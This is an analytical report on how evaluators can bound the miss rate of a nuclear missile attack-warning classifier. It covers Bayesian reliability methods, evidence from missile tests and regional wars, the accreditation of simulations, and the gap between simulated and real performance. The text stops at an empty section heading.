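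The fullest published example is from a research reactor in Idaho. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) tested the control system of one of the reactor's experimental water loops. The system has to signal a shutdown when conditions in the loop become dangerous. The researchers began with 200 combinations of component failures that could cause an accident, built from 44 basic events such as a blocked strainer. They drew combinations at random, weighted toward the more frequent ones, and used thirteen models to set the details of each failure, such as how many seconds a valve took to close. A simulator turned each case into readings of temperature, pressure and flow, which a computer fed to the real control system.

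The system passed all 10,000 tests, by the team's final count. In a first round, 27 shutdown signals had come late and 964 early. The team removed artificial noise from the inputs, recalibrated the equipment and ran everything again. This time 45 signals were late and 16 early. The team attributed these to small inaccuracies in the modules that pass signals in and out, and did not count them as failures. That was reasonable, since their time limit was stricter than the design required, but the result depends heavily on this decision. With no failures, the estimated failure probability was 1 in 10,000, which was the design goal. Counting the 45 late signals as failures would have raised the estimate to 46 in 10,000.

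That estimate also treats the 10,000 runs as independent. If the correlation between any two runs using the same one of the 13 failure models were 0.5, the 10,000 runs would be equivalent to at most 26 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 11%. The true correlation may be much lower.

Reactor engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, so they can test each kind of accident in proportion to how often it should occur. Attack-warning evaluators have no such frequencies for nuclear attacks, and adversaries choose how to attack. A classifier with an average miss rate of 1% across 100 equally weighted templates might miss every attack of one kind. An adversary who found that out would use that kind of attack, so the average would not predict the chance of missing a real attack.

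### Letting earlier evidence count

The bounds so far leave out what the evaluators knew before the test. They may have reviewed the code, tested earlier versions and watched the same team build other classifiers. Bayes' rule lets them use that knowledge, but it requires a *prior*, a complete statement of how likely they consider each possible miss rate. Few people hold beliefs that detailed, so analysts often pick a curve that makes the calculation easy, and its shape can affect the answer as much as the evidence does.

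*Conservative Bayesian inference* does not require choosing a curve. The evaluators state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1%". The analyst then uses whichever prior fits this statement and gives the least support to the claim they want to make.

Suppose they want to claim that the miss rate is no higher than 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, the worst rate that their statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1%, because a classifier there fails the requirement but is the hardest such classifier to catch out. After n independent trials without a miss, their confidence in the claim is at least

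0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 83 trials, compared with the 299 in the first table. The two 95% figures don't mean quite the same thing, since the new one is a probability about the classifier itself. Much of the support for the new figure comes from the earlier evidence, so that evidence needs as much scrutiny as the trials.

The method can also show when evidence is too vague for further testing to raise confidence. If the evaluators can say only that they are 90% sure the miss rate is no higher than 1%, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on a miss rate of exactly 1% and the other 10% on a rate just above it. No number of trials can separate the two rates, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90%.

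Salako and Zhao extended the method to evaluators who are not certain that their trials are independent. They found that confidence rises with successes at first, but eventually falls towards zero. The example shows this if one percentage point of the 10% set aside for a bad classifier is moved to the possibility that the classifier is bad *and* all the trials have the same result. Confidence in the 1% claim then rises from 90% to 98% after 500 successes, but falls to 92% after 2,000 and 38% after 5,000. Even a classifier with a miss rate of 0.1% should miss about five attacks in 5,000, so if it misses none, the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with the trials. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be too easy, or that the program checking the answers may not notice failures.

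In their preliminary results, the fall is much gentler if the evaluators give some weight to the possibility that the software has no faults. Allowing for that possibility may be reasonable for a simple shutdown rule, but it is hard to defend for a classifier that has to pick faint signals out of noise, because even the best possible design would miss some. If a classifier detects every one of many thousands of simulated attacks, evaluators should therefore examine the simulator before they lower their estimate of the miss rate.

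A nuclear warning classifier may face one attack in its lifetime, if any, so officials may care less about its long-run miss rate than about whether it would catch the next attack. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) provides worst-case values for that kind of prediction, the probability that software will handle its future demands without failing.

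These calculations give the worst case only if their assumptions hold. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses claiming very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong, even when done in good faith. A rough correction is to include the chance of such an error. If there is a 5% chance that the whole test was invalid, and the classifier would then miss half of all attacks, this adds 2.5 percentage points to the probability of missing an attack. A bound of 0.1% from the trials would add little to that.

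### Carrying evidence over to a new version

When a classifier changes, its evaluators usually have far more evidence about the old version than about the new one. Salako and Zhao cite two studies that use conservative Bayesian inference to apply evidence about an old system to a new one when there is reason to think the new one is an improvement. In a simplified version of the argument, if the evaluators are 95% sure that the old version met a given bound and 90% sure that the new version is no worse, they can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the bound, because the chance that at least one of those beliefs is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%.

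Suppose the bound for the old version was 0.1% and the new version has to stay below 1%. If the evaluators are initially 85% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, they need 134 successful independent trials to reach 95% confidence. If they are only 50% sure, they need 348, which is more than the 299 they would need by ignoring the old version and using the simple bound. The old evidence is therefore useful only if they have good reason to believe that the change did no harm.

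According to Littlewood and Strigini, such grounds would involve a small change to a system whose parts interact in ways that engineers fully understand, so that the engineers can show which behaviour the change could affect. A new screen layout on a computer that is physically separate from the classifier would probably qualify. A repair to the detection code might not, because a bad fix can introduce a fault far worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini also say that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

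A retrained classifier is harder to assess because retraining can alter thousands or millions of internal values at once, and engineers can rarely tell from those values which attacks the new version will treat differently. They can run both versions on the same set of attacks and count the disagreements. The new version's miss rate cannot exceed the old one's plus the share of attacks on which the two disagree. But showing that disagreements are rare takes as many independent attacks as testing the new version directly, and developers must not have tuned the new version on those attacks. Agreement on the operational record does not help, because that record contains no attacks.

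Test results can become outdated even when the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that engineers have no method for converting it to another. After a satellite is replaced or an adversary introduces a new missile, the classifier may no longer receive the kinds of inputs used in the old trials. Evaluators can reuse those trials only for attacks that would still produce the same sensor data.

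Reactor engineers tend to rely on fresh tests. The 50,000 tests planned for Hinkley Point C are for the final release. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2024), reported that version 1 of the protection system was undergoing functional tests in Germany, but that version 2 was effectively the one for delivery. Littlewood and Strigini similarly say that the risk of replacing an alarm system is relatively easy to assess only if the new model mimics the old one almost perfectly.

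## Missile tests, space launches and regional wars as partial evidence

Missiles fly often, even though nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack. States test them, armies fire them in wars, and space rockets with similar engines launch several times a week. Each of these is a *surrogate event*, a real event that resembles part of an attack. The exhaust, weather and sensor noise are real, so evaluators don't have to rely on a programmer's assumptions about them. But none of these events resembles a whole attack, so evaluators have to divide the classifier's job into parts and determine which events test each part.

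| Sub-task | Real events that test it |
|---|---|
| See the hot exhaust | Any missile or space launch in a satellite's view |
| Identify the type of missile | Foreign tests and wartime launches, if analysts know from other evidence what flew |
| Track the missile | Launches within range of a radar |
| Predict where it will land | Tests with a known target area, and wartime missiles that someone saw land |
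| Count the missiles in a raid | Wartime salvos |
| Judge whether it is a nuclear attack | Only events where the right answer is "no" |

Routine launch reports cover much of this list. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a partly redacted directive on warning for regional commanders, required crews to announce by voice whether there was one launch or several, the nearest country, the heading, the areas at risk and the earliest time of impact. Evaluators can later check most of this against what happened. But for missiles classed as "strategic", crews were to give "none" for the areas at risk and could leave out the impact time. Another part of the network presumably made those predictions. Even an accurate regional record may therefore contain no impact predictions for the missiles that matter most in a nuclear attack.

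If each of the six tasks depends on the ones before it, the probability of recognising an attack is the product of their success rates. Suppose surrogate events show that a classifier succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first five. The product of those five rates is about 95%, so the classifier would miss about 5% of attacks even if it were perfect at the sixth task, and all of them if it always failed at the sixth. Surrogate events can therefore show that a classifier is bad, but they can't show on their own that it is good. This calculation is a simplification, since a classifier might get a missile's type wrong and still recognise the attack.

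### Launch counts without a denominator

The Missile Warning Center processed more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches in about two years (Shafran, 2026, *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony*). Lieutenant General David Miller, head of the Space Force's Space Operations Command, said in Grim's *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* that Mission Delta 4, the unit that runs the service's warning satellites and radars, tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in the two years to July 2025.

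The 7,700 events include only those that reached the center, so a launch that nobody noticed would not be in the total. The count therefore can't support the upper bound of about 0.04% on the rate of missed launches that 7,700 independent trials without a miss would give. To calculate a miss rate, evaluators need a list of launches compiled without the warning system's help.

Such a list exists for space launches, because a rocket that reaches orbit leaves objects there that others can find. Evaluators could compare it with the warning reports and count the launches that the reports missed. They would first have to learn what the 190 includes. It cannot include every launch in the two years, because there were more than 250 orbital launch attempts in 2024 alone. Space rockets are an easy test of detecting exhaust, since most are larger and brighter than missiles. They are more useful for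 testing discrimination, because the classifier has to detect the rocket without classifying it as an attack.

In a war, the independent list might come from radar. If radars tracked 150 missiles and the satellites had reported 145 of them, the satellites' miss rate would be about 3.3%. This works only if the radars found the missiles without help from the satellites. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, published in March 2026, the American command network receives missile reports based on infrared satellite data and also directs some radars where to look. A radar directed by satellite data will seldom find a launch that the satellites missed, so its list will make them look nearly perfect. Evaluators should use only the radar tracks that began without a satellite's cue.

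The official definition of a miss also excludes some missed launches, because it covers only those that met the criteria for a report. In the 2004 directive, Strategic Command based those criteria on earlier operational launches. If a new missile looked different from those earlier launches, it might not meet the criteria, and a failure to report it would not count as a miss.

### Test flights are announced, single and friendly

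The United States regularly launches unarmed Minuteman III missiles from California, in a series called Glory Trip. These flights are the closest match to an attacking missile that American evaluators can arrange, because the Minuteman is a real intercontinental missile. The Air Force also knows exactly when each missile left and where it landed. The Missile Defense Agency used Glory Trips 252 and 253, in February and May 2025, to collect data and exercise its communication links. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, did not require a test plan for either flight and did not observe them.

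These flights are meant to test the missile. The U.S. Space Force describes Glory Trip 254, in November 2025, as an evaluation of the missile's reliability, readiness and accuracy. Data for warning software are a by-product, and they concern a missile that would never attack the United States. The flight in May 2025 carried one re-entry vehicle, according to the U.S. Space Force, so it could not show how the network handles several warheads from one missile. Failed flights also have some value, because a missile that strays from its planned flight is a harder test of tracking. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for the previous year reports that Glory Trip 248, in November 2023, "had anomalies".

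Foreign tests are better evidence for identifying missile types. In October 2024 North Korea tested the Hwasong-19, a solid-fuel missile that can probably carry a nuclear weapon anywhere in North America, the American commander for continental defence told senators (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The launch gave the satellites a chance to record the exhaust of a missile that might one day be used in an attack. The same commander said that NORAD had detected and assessed "numerous" North Korean launches in 12 months, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Top Northcom, NORAD Officer Highlights Trio of Homeland Security Concerns*. But North Korea usually fires its long-range missiles almost straight up, so that they land in the sea nearby. The exhaust early in these flights may resemble that of an attacking missile, but the rest of the flight does not resemble an attack.

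Analysts also have to know what type of missile flew, which they might learn from photographs or the launching state's announcement. If they take the type from the classifier's own report, the classifier will be right every time by definition.

These tests introduce selection bias because the launches evaluators can observe differ systematically from the ones they care about. States often announce tests in advance to keep ships and aircraft away, and most tests involve a single missile from a known site. The network may also prepare for an expected launch. The 2004 directive had the Missile Warning Center send its stations "period of interest" information and allowed the Center to add areas for them to watch. An attacker would try to avoid giving the network such advance notice.

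Suppose a system misses 0.1% of single, expected launches and 20% of launches in a surprise raid. If 98% of the launches in its record are of the first kind and 2% are of the second, its overall miss rate will be about 0.5%, far below the rate in a surprise attack. Evaluators can avoid this underestimate by calculating a separate miss rate for each class of launch, but the classes that matter most will have the fewest cases.

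### Wartime raids, 1991 to 2026

Wars provide launches that are hostile, often unannounced and sometimes numerous. According to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026), the Defense Support Program satellites detected Iraq's regional missile launches in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States had built those satellites to watch for long-range Soviet missiles, and the war showed that they could also detect smaller ones. Long-range missiles usually burn longer and brighter, so detecting regional missiles is encouraging evidence that a system would detect long-range ones too. But Albon does not say how many launches the satellites detected or missed. The Space Force also retired the last two in September 2026, so the 1991 results come from a system that no recertification will cover.

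On 13 April 2024 Iran launched some 300 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones at Israel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. Ayre (2026) writes in *Seconds Matter*, an official profile of a missile warning officer, that the attack included more than 150 missiles. When Iran attacked again that October, the officer's team tracked and reported nearly 200 missiles and cut its processing time by more than 38%. Ayre doesn't give the original processing time or the number of errors. Because crews were working differently by October, evaluators can't simply add the results from the two attacks together.

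Official tests had been far smaller. In October 2023 a Navy ship engaged two ballistic and two cruise missile targets at once, in what DOT&E called the largest integrated air and missile defence test in the Indo-Pacific up to then. A year later, the warning crews had to report about 50 times as many missiles in one attack.

A raid of 200 missiles is still much weaker evidence about the miss rate than 200 launches spread over several years, countries and types of missile. The missiles in a raid fly on the same night, from the same country, under the same satellites, and many are of the same type. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the formula for repeated simulations makes the raid equivalent to about two independent trials. Even at 0.1, it is equivalent to only about ten. However, only the raid tests whether the system can count many missiles at once.

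Counting accuracy is hard to check because only Iran knows how many missiles it fired. One counting error, which the 2004 directive calls a "double release", occurs when a station reports one missile under two track numbers. The voice report distinguishes only between single and multiple launches, so evaluators would need the underlying tracks to tell whether a crew that correctly reported "multiple" had seen 20 missiles or 200.

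The best official assessment of recent wartime performance is DOT&E's report of March 2026, which covers the year to September 2025, including the 12-day war between Iran and Israel in June. The Missile Defense Agency had analysed how its systems performed in real events, and DOT&E called this work "highly valuable" for assessing performance, improving software and procedures, and deciding what to add to future tests. The agency's transportable AN/TPY-2 radars tracked Iranian and Houthi missiles during raids. These are positive cases for tracking, under conditions that no test had reproduced, but the public report does not give the number of missiles the radars tracked or lost.

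Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has faced Russian missiles in Ukraine, but DOT&E could not assess its performance there because the office "does not have access to the U.S. Army's data". Those data would be especially useful because Russia is one of the few states that could launch a massed nuclear attack, though the missiles it fires at Ukraine are not the ones it would use in such an attack. To use wartime launches as evidence for a certificate, evaluators need access to the records, which may belong to another service or country.

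The war that began in February 2026 added many more launches but few published results. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reports that General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April that American space systems were effective in quickly detecting Iranian launches. Diálogo Américas reported that infrared satellites detect launches "within seconds". The head of the Missile Defense Agency, Collins (2026), told Congress that the agency's systems had saved thousands of lives in the past year, a result that depends on interceptors as well as warning. The chief of the Space Force declined to discuss specifics, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Saltzman*. None of these statements includes the number of missed launches, so they cannot support an estimate of the miss rate, though the classified records may.

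### How an intercontinental attack would differ

Regional missiles are smaller than intercontinental ones, so a satellite that reliably detects them should also detect intercontinental missiles in the same weather, at the same viewing angle and with the same settings. The settings may differ, though, because operators accept more false reports in regional warning to get alerts faster. Strategic warning may use a higher threshold and therefore miss more launches, so a miss rate measured in a regional war could understate the rate for strategic warning, even with the same satellites and software.

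A one-degree error in a missile's heading shifts its predicted landing point by about 28 kilometres at a range of 1,600 kilometres, roughly the distance from Iran to Israel, and by about 110 kilometres at a range of 10,000 kilometres. Accurate predictions in a regional war therefore do not show that the software could distinguish an intercontinental attack on a missile field from one on a nearby city.

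The AN/TPY-2 is also not one of the large radars that would confirm an attack on North America, and those radars have been tested against few realistic targets. In June 2025 the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a target built to represent an intercontinental missile. According to DOT&E, the Space Force used modelling and simulation to evaluate an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification on the older warning radar at Clear, also in Alaska.

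A large attack is easier to notice than a small one. If a system has a 10% chance of missing each missile, and the misses are independent, it will miss all of a ten-missile salvo only one time in ten billion. But a single failure, such as the loss of a satellite, could make the system miss every missile. If such a failure has a 1% chance of occurring during the attack, the chance of missing the whole salvo is also about 1%. Large attacks are also harder to count. An intercontinental attack might involve hundreds of missiles launched from several regions and from submarines, and some would carry several warheads that separate after the engines stop, when there is no exhaust left to detect.

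**Countermeasures and jamming.** DOT&E says that tests and simulations have covered only a limited range of countermeasures, electronic attacks and raid sizes. Real raids do little to fill this gap. Iran was never a substantial threat to American assets in space, according to Defense One's *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (2026). An attack by Russia or China could begin with jamming or with strikes on the satellites.

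The 2026 war provided real cases of attacks on ground sensors. Iran damaged an AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar on the first day of the war and apparently destroyed an AN/TPY-2 radar in Jordan soon afterwards, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. The radar in Qatar belongs to the same family as the ones in the United States, Greenland and England that watch for a nuclear attack. Photographs taken from the ground showed the damage to it in April, but The Aviationist (2026) could not tell from them whether the radar still worked.

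Iran chose these targets deliberately. An Associated Press analysis, in ABC News' *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), found that Iran at first concentrated on aircraft hangars and systems that detect incoming strikes. It was still targeting radars in November, when it attacked one in Bahrain. US Central Command denied that Iran had destroyed that radar, according to CNA's *Iran targeted US radar system in Bahrain* (2026).

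Evaluators could compare warning performance before and after each radar loss to learn how the classifier behaves without that sensor. Nobody has published such a comparison. TWZ saw claims that damaged radars had delayed warnings of Iranian missiles but could not find their source. It also notes that fewer radars mean fewer ways to check whether a track is a false positive. Under dual phenomenology, losing a radar could also leave a real attack unconfirmed.

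Iran said that it had used a missile in the Qatar strike, but Ynet reported assessments that the weapon was probably a drone. Drones do not produce the rocket exhaust that warning satellites detect. A nuclear attack that began with drone strikes on radars might therefore give the classifier nothing to detect in its opening minutes except the loss of data from some of its sensors.

Evaluators can use this evidence to put rough bounds on the miss rate. Suppose they expect 70% of the missiles in an attack to belong to classes tested by surrogate events, and the system misses 1% of those. The other 30% belong to untested classes, such as new missiles launched under jamming, where the miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall miss rate per missile would then be between 0.7% and 30.7%. More launches in the tested classes would hardly narrow that range.

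### Judging intent

No launch so far has been a nuclear attack, so the right answer to the last sub-task has always been "no". Some of these cases were difficult. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, the first time that two nuclear-armed states had exchanged missile and drone strikes. The Missile Warning Center's crews gave the first notification, according to Shafran. A false report of a nuclear attack then could have been disastrous. The absence of one is therefore more useful to an evaluator than it would be on a quiet day, but it is still evidence only about false alarms.

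Real attacks with conventional weapons, which commanders have also had to recognise, are partial positive cases. But commanders had strong reasons to expect some of them, such as Iran's strikes in 2026, which came after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. A nuclear attack might come with less notice, and a missile's exhaust does not show whether its warhead is nuclear. Commanders have to judge that from the number of missiles, their launch sites, their likely targets and the political situation, and no real event has combined these as a nuclear attack would.

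Evaluators therefore have positive cases for five of the six sub-tasks. They have thousands of cases for detecting exhaust. The cases for identifying missiles cover only types that states have tested or fired. Most cases for tracking and impact prediction come from missiles fired over regional distances or from single test flights, and the cases for counting come from a few raids of up to about 200 missiles. Evaluators have no positive case for judging that a set of launches is a nuclear attack.

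## Simulated attacks and how simulations are accredited

No test flight or regional war combines everything that a nuclear attack would, so evaluators have to simulate one on a computer. They can model 300 missiles rising at once from silos and submarines, add jamming, and repeat the attack thousands of times. How much they learn about a real attack depends on how closely the simulated sensor data match what real missiles would produce.

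### From threat model to score

A simulated attack begins with a *threat model*, a description of how an adversary's missiles would behave and how they would appear to the sensors. Intelligence analysts estimate each missile's fuel, thrust, number of stages and burn time. They also describe how many missiles the adversary would launch, from where, in what order, and with what decoys and jamming. A program then calculates each missile's position and speed throughout its flight.

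A second model calculates what would reach the sensor. For a satellite, that is the infrared light from the exhaust plume, minus what the air absorbs. The plume's light varies with the fuel, the altitude and the viewing angle. For a radar, it is an echo. The echo's strength depends on the missile's size, shape and orientation, and falls with the fourth power of distance. If a warhead reflected half as much as in the threat model, the radar would first detect it at about 84% of the expected range.

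The sensor model turns that light or echo into the data the sensor would send to the ground, including blur, noise and interference. Unless engineers insert the signal into live data, the clouds and glare are simulated too. The data then go into the processing software, which should be the exact version in service. Finally, the evaluators score the output, and because they wrote the attack, they know the right answer and can count misses, late reports and wrong missile totals.

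An error at the start of this chain carries through to the end. The earlier classifier, with a threshold of 4, misses 2.3% of attacks that score around 6. If its score is proportional to the brightness of the exhaust and the threat model makes the exhaust 20% too bright, real attacks will score around 5 when simulated ones score around 6. The classifier will then miss 15.9% of real attacks, even if every other model in the chain is perfect.

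### Digital runs and real hardware

In an *all-digital* simulation, the whole chain is software, often including a stand-in for the processing equipment. It can run faster than real time, and many copies can run at once. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* simulation, engineers feed the artificial signals into the actual equipment, or an identical set in a laboratory. This can expose faults that a digital model leaves out, such as a processor that cannot keep up with 300 missiles. But the equipment runs at its normal speed, so one laboratory would need about seven months of non-stop running to simulate 10,000 attacks of 30 minutes each.

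A hardware-in-the-loop test uses real equipment, but the missiles and their exhaust still come from the threat model, so errors in that model can make the measured miss rate wrong.

The Missile Defense Agency ran five hardware-in-the-loop ground tests in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to DOT&E, whose staff observed none of them. One test focused on new functions of the Long Range Discrimination Radar. In September 2025, the agency also ran detailed simulations of ship-based defences against selected ballistic and hypersonic missiles.

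### Verification, validation and accreditation

Before officials rely on a simulation, they are supposed to put it through three checks, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines:

- *Verification* establishes that the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications.
- *Validation* establishes how accurately it represents the real world for a specific use.
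- *Accreditation* is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use.

If a programmer enters a burn time in minutes where the code expects seconds, verification should catch the mistake. If the code faithfully simulates a liquid-fuelled missile but the adversary's missile burns solid fuel, the simulation will pass verification but should fail validation. An official might then accredit a corrected simulation for testing whether the software detects single launches, but not for testing whether it can count the missiles in a raid.

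Engineers validate a simulation by comparing it with a referent, ideally measurements from the real world (*referent data*). The instruction defines a referent more loosely, as "a codified body of knowledge" about the thing being modelled, so an intelligence assessment could qualify. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. For a missile that has never flown in view of American sensors, validation may therefore mean checking one intelligence product against another.

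The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for operational tests of missile defence and other systems. The operational test agency first decides how much uncertainty it will accept. Engineers then collect live data from tests, training or combat, reproduce the same conditions in the simulation and compare the results. If the match is good enough, the agency accredits the simulation. Unless DOT&E grants a waiver, the agency must do this before it carries out the "runs for record", whose results count in the evaluation.

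Engineers must not validate a simulation with the data they used to create, fit or train it. If they adjust a plume model until it matches satellite recordings of Iran's April 2024 raid, comparing it with those recordings again would show only that the adjustment had worked. They could instead simulate the October raid and compare the result with the October recordings.

When live data are missing, the manual allows several other ways to validate a simulation. Engineers can compare it with a more detailed simulation, ask experts to review it, or test how much its output changes when they vary an input. They can extrapolate from physical laws, provided they state the limits and quantify the uncertainty. They can also break a model into parts and validate each part and each connection between parts. For a simulated nuclear attack, they might check the plume model against Minuteman test flights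 and the noise model against a satellite's daily data.

The connections between models need as much care as the models themselves. If the plume model and the sensor model both subtract the light absorbed by the air, each may be accurate on its own, but the combined simulation will make every missile too dim. The manual warns that accredited models with different assumptions can give wrong results when engineers combine them.

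The manual also says that a lack of live data "may prevent the accreditation" of a simulation for the conditions concerned. This wording leaves officials room to accredit a simulation of something nobody has measured. If they accredited a simulated nuclear attack, they would be accepting an extrapolation, because nobody could have compared the simulated attack with a real one.

These rules appear to be current. As of April 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no replacement for the 2024 testing instruction that the manual implements.

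### What the Pentagon's test office found

Accreditation has fallen short of what the rules require. DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops threat models, which can take several years each. In fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E, over 90% of the element and sensor models used in ground tests were accredited, but critical components such as the newer threat models were not. DOT&E judged the simulations inadequate for operational assessments.

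The 90% figure covers the easier part of the chain. American engineers can measure their own radars whenever they like, but they cannot do the same with a new North Korean missile. If the simulated missile is inaccurate, the simulation will give the wrong miss rate even if its radar model is accurate.

In November 2023 the Army tested a new radar for its Patriot batteries, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor, in a three-day simulated air battle with hardware in the loop. Nobody had accredited the simulation, although the plan DOT&E had approved required accreditation. DOT&E ruled the assessment inadequate because it could not be sure that the results "represented reality". The ruling left open how well the radar would perform in a real battle. The Army had only conditional accreditation for the scenarios in the next round of tests, and DOT&E reported that the problems persisted.

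The Missile Defense Agency had also been developing an all-digital simulation of its whole system, the End-to-End Digital Integrated System-Level Simulation. The agency removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in fiscal 2025. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. The agency has also struggled to keep its real-time test equipment able to handle increasingly complex models of threats and defences.

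The agency's models gained independent accreditation at a faster rate, though Patriot still lacked an accredited model in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2024 the agency and its testers set up a working group to share and validate models of regional threats. The following year, a rehearsal before a series of ground tests exposed many integration problems early enough to deal with them. The agency also received $530 million towards replacing two ageing ships that collect data during flight tests, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*. The new ships could supply more referent data, but the agency does not expect both to be fully operational until fiscal 2031.

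The shortage of threat models extends beyond missile defence. DOT&E found that only two threat models validated by the intelligence community were available for operational tests of recent electronic warfare programmes for ships.

Only some of these findings apply to attack warning. DOT&E's complaint about models of the debris left by an interception matters little, because attack warning has to detect missiles but not hit them. The gaps in newer threat models, jamming and large raids matter a great deal, because attack warning uses some of the same satellites and radars as missile defence, against the same adversaries.

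Later findings may not become public, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the threat models have caught up. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff, and that November he told the department to reduce its oversight of testing, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). A watchdog found that staff cuts had let weapons reach the forces with "undocumented shortfalls" (Scanlon, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In August 2026 the Pentagon scrapped its public weapons testing reports (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

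### How far the real miss rate can exceed the simulated one

Even if officials accredit the simulation and the classifier detects nearly every simulated attack, it may miss a much larger share of real attacks than of simulated ones. A short derivation shows how much larger.

For a given version of the classifier, let M be the set of all sensor data that it would fail to label as an attack. The simulated miss rate is S(M), the probability that a simulated attack produces data in M. The real miss rate is R(M), the same probability for a real attack. The *total variation distance* between real and simulated attacks, d, is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of sensor data:

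d = the maximum of |R(A) − S(A)| over all sets A

The distance is 0 if real and simulated attacks produce the same data equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same data. Since M is one of the sets that A can be, the difference for M cannot exceed d:

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + d

If tests put an upper bound of 0.1% on the simulated miss rate and d is 0.2, the real miss rate could be as high as 20.1%. This table shows how.

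| Exhaust as it appears to the satellite | Share of simulated attacks | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 70% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Dim | 0.1% | 20.1% |

The largest difference is 20 percentage points, for dim attacks, so d is 0.2 (assuming that real and simulated attacks in the same row look alike). A classifier that misses every dim attack and nothing else has a simulated miss rate of 0.1% and a real one of 20.1%. A classifier that misses only one bright attack in 700 has the same simulated miss rate, but its real miss rate is slightly below 0.1%. The formula therefore gives the worst-case real miss rate rather than a prediction of the actual one.

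More runs reduce only the first term, and runs from the same template barely reduce it. A million independent successes would bring that term close to zero but leave the 20 points from d. The Department of Defense manual calls this kind of error systematic, meaning it does not depend on the number of samples.

To estimate d, evaluators would need recordings of real attacks. With equal numbers of real and simulated recordings, they could train a program to tell the two apart. The best possible program would be right with probability (1 + d) ÷ 2, which is 60% when d is 0.2. If a program managed 75% on fresh recordings, d would have to be at least about 0.5. Engineers can run this check on missile tests and wartime launches, but not on nuclear attacks. If the program easily told real launches from simulated ones, they would have good reason to distrust the simulator. But a simulator might reproduce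 a single Minuteman flight perfectly and still be very inaccurate for a massed launch under jamming.

Comparing raw data can also make d misleadingly large. A small flaw in the simulated noise might let a program recognise almost every simulated recording, which would put d near 1 and make the bound useless, even if the flaw had no effect on the classifier. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the classifier's scores for real and simulated launches. The bound still holds for scores, since a miss depends only on whether the score is below the threshold. But a new version of the classifier will produce different scores, so evaluators would have to repeat the comparison at each recertification. They would also still have no scores from real attacks to compare.

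Any value of d for a nuclear attack is therefore a judgement. To certify a real miss rate below 5% from a simulated bound of 0.1%, officials would need to believe that d is below 0.049, meaning that at least 95% of real attacks could be paired with simulated attacks that produce identical data, or at least identical scores. They would have to defend that belief with physics and intelligence, because the test results have no bearing on it.

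### When one threat model both trains and tests the classifier

Developers who use machine learning have no real attacks to train on either, so they may use the evaluators' threat model. To keep training separate from testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep an independent test set that contains none of the training examples and that the developers never see. But that set may consist of real data, synthetic data or both. The manual covers software that learns from labelled examples, as a warning classifier might, but not yet generative AI.

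A test can be circular even if none of its examples were used in training. Suppose the threat model lists a new missile's engine burn time as 180 seconds, when it is really 120. The developers simulate thousands of launches, and the classifier learns to treat a long burn as a sign of an attack. The testers then simulate thousands more with different weather, sun angles and launch sites, but every missile still burns for 180 seconds. The classifier passes the test but could miss the real missile.

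This training also makes the worst case in the formula more likely. It removes misses on the kinds of data that the simulator produces often, so the remaining misses tend to be on data that it produces rarely or never, such as the dim exhausts in the table. If real attacks produce those data more often than the simulator does, the real miss rate can exceed the simulated one by almost the full distance d. Hand-written software can have the same problem, for example if an engineer takes a minimum burn time from the same mistaken intelligence.

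The manual also requires the independent set to include examples unlike the training data, which would expose the error if the testers varied the burn time as well as the weather. However, the set must also use existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, which describe attacks that planners already expect. The manual suggests measuring how closely a test set represents the operational environment. Evaluators can do that for ordinary days from the operational record, but for an attack they would again need the missing recordings.

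### Independent simulators and varied threats

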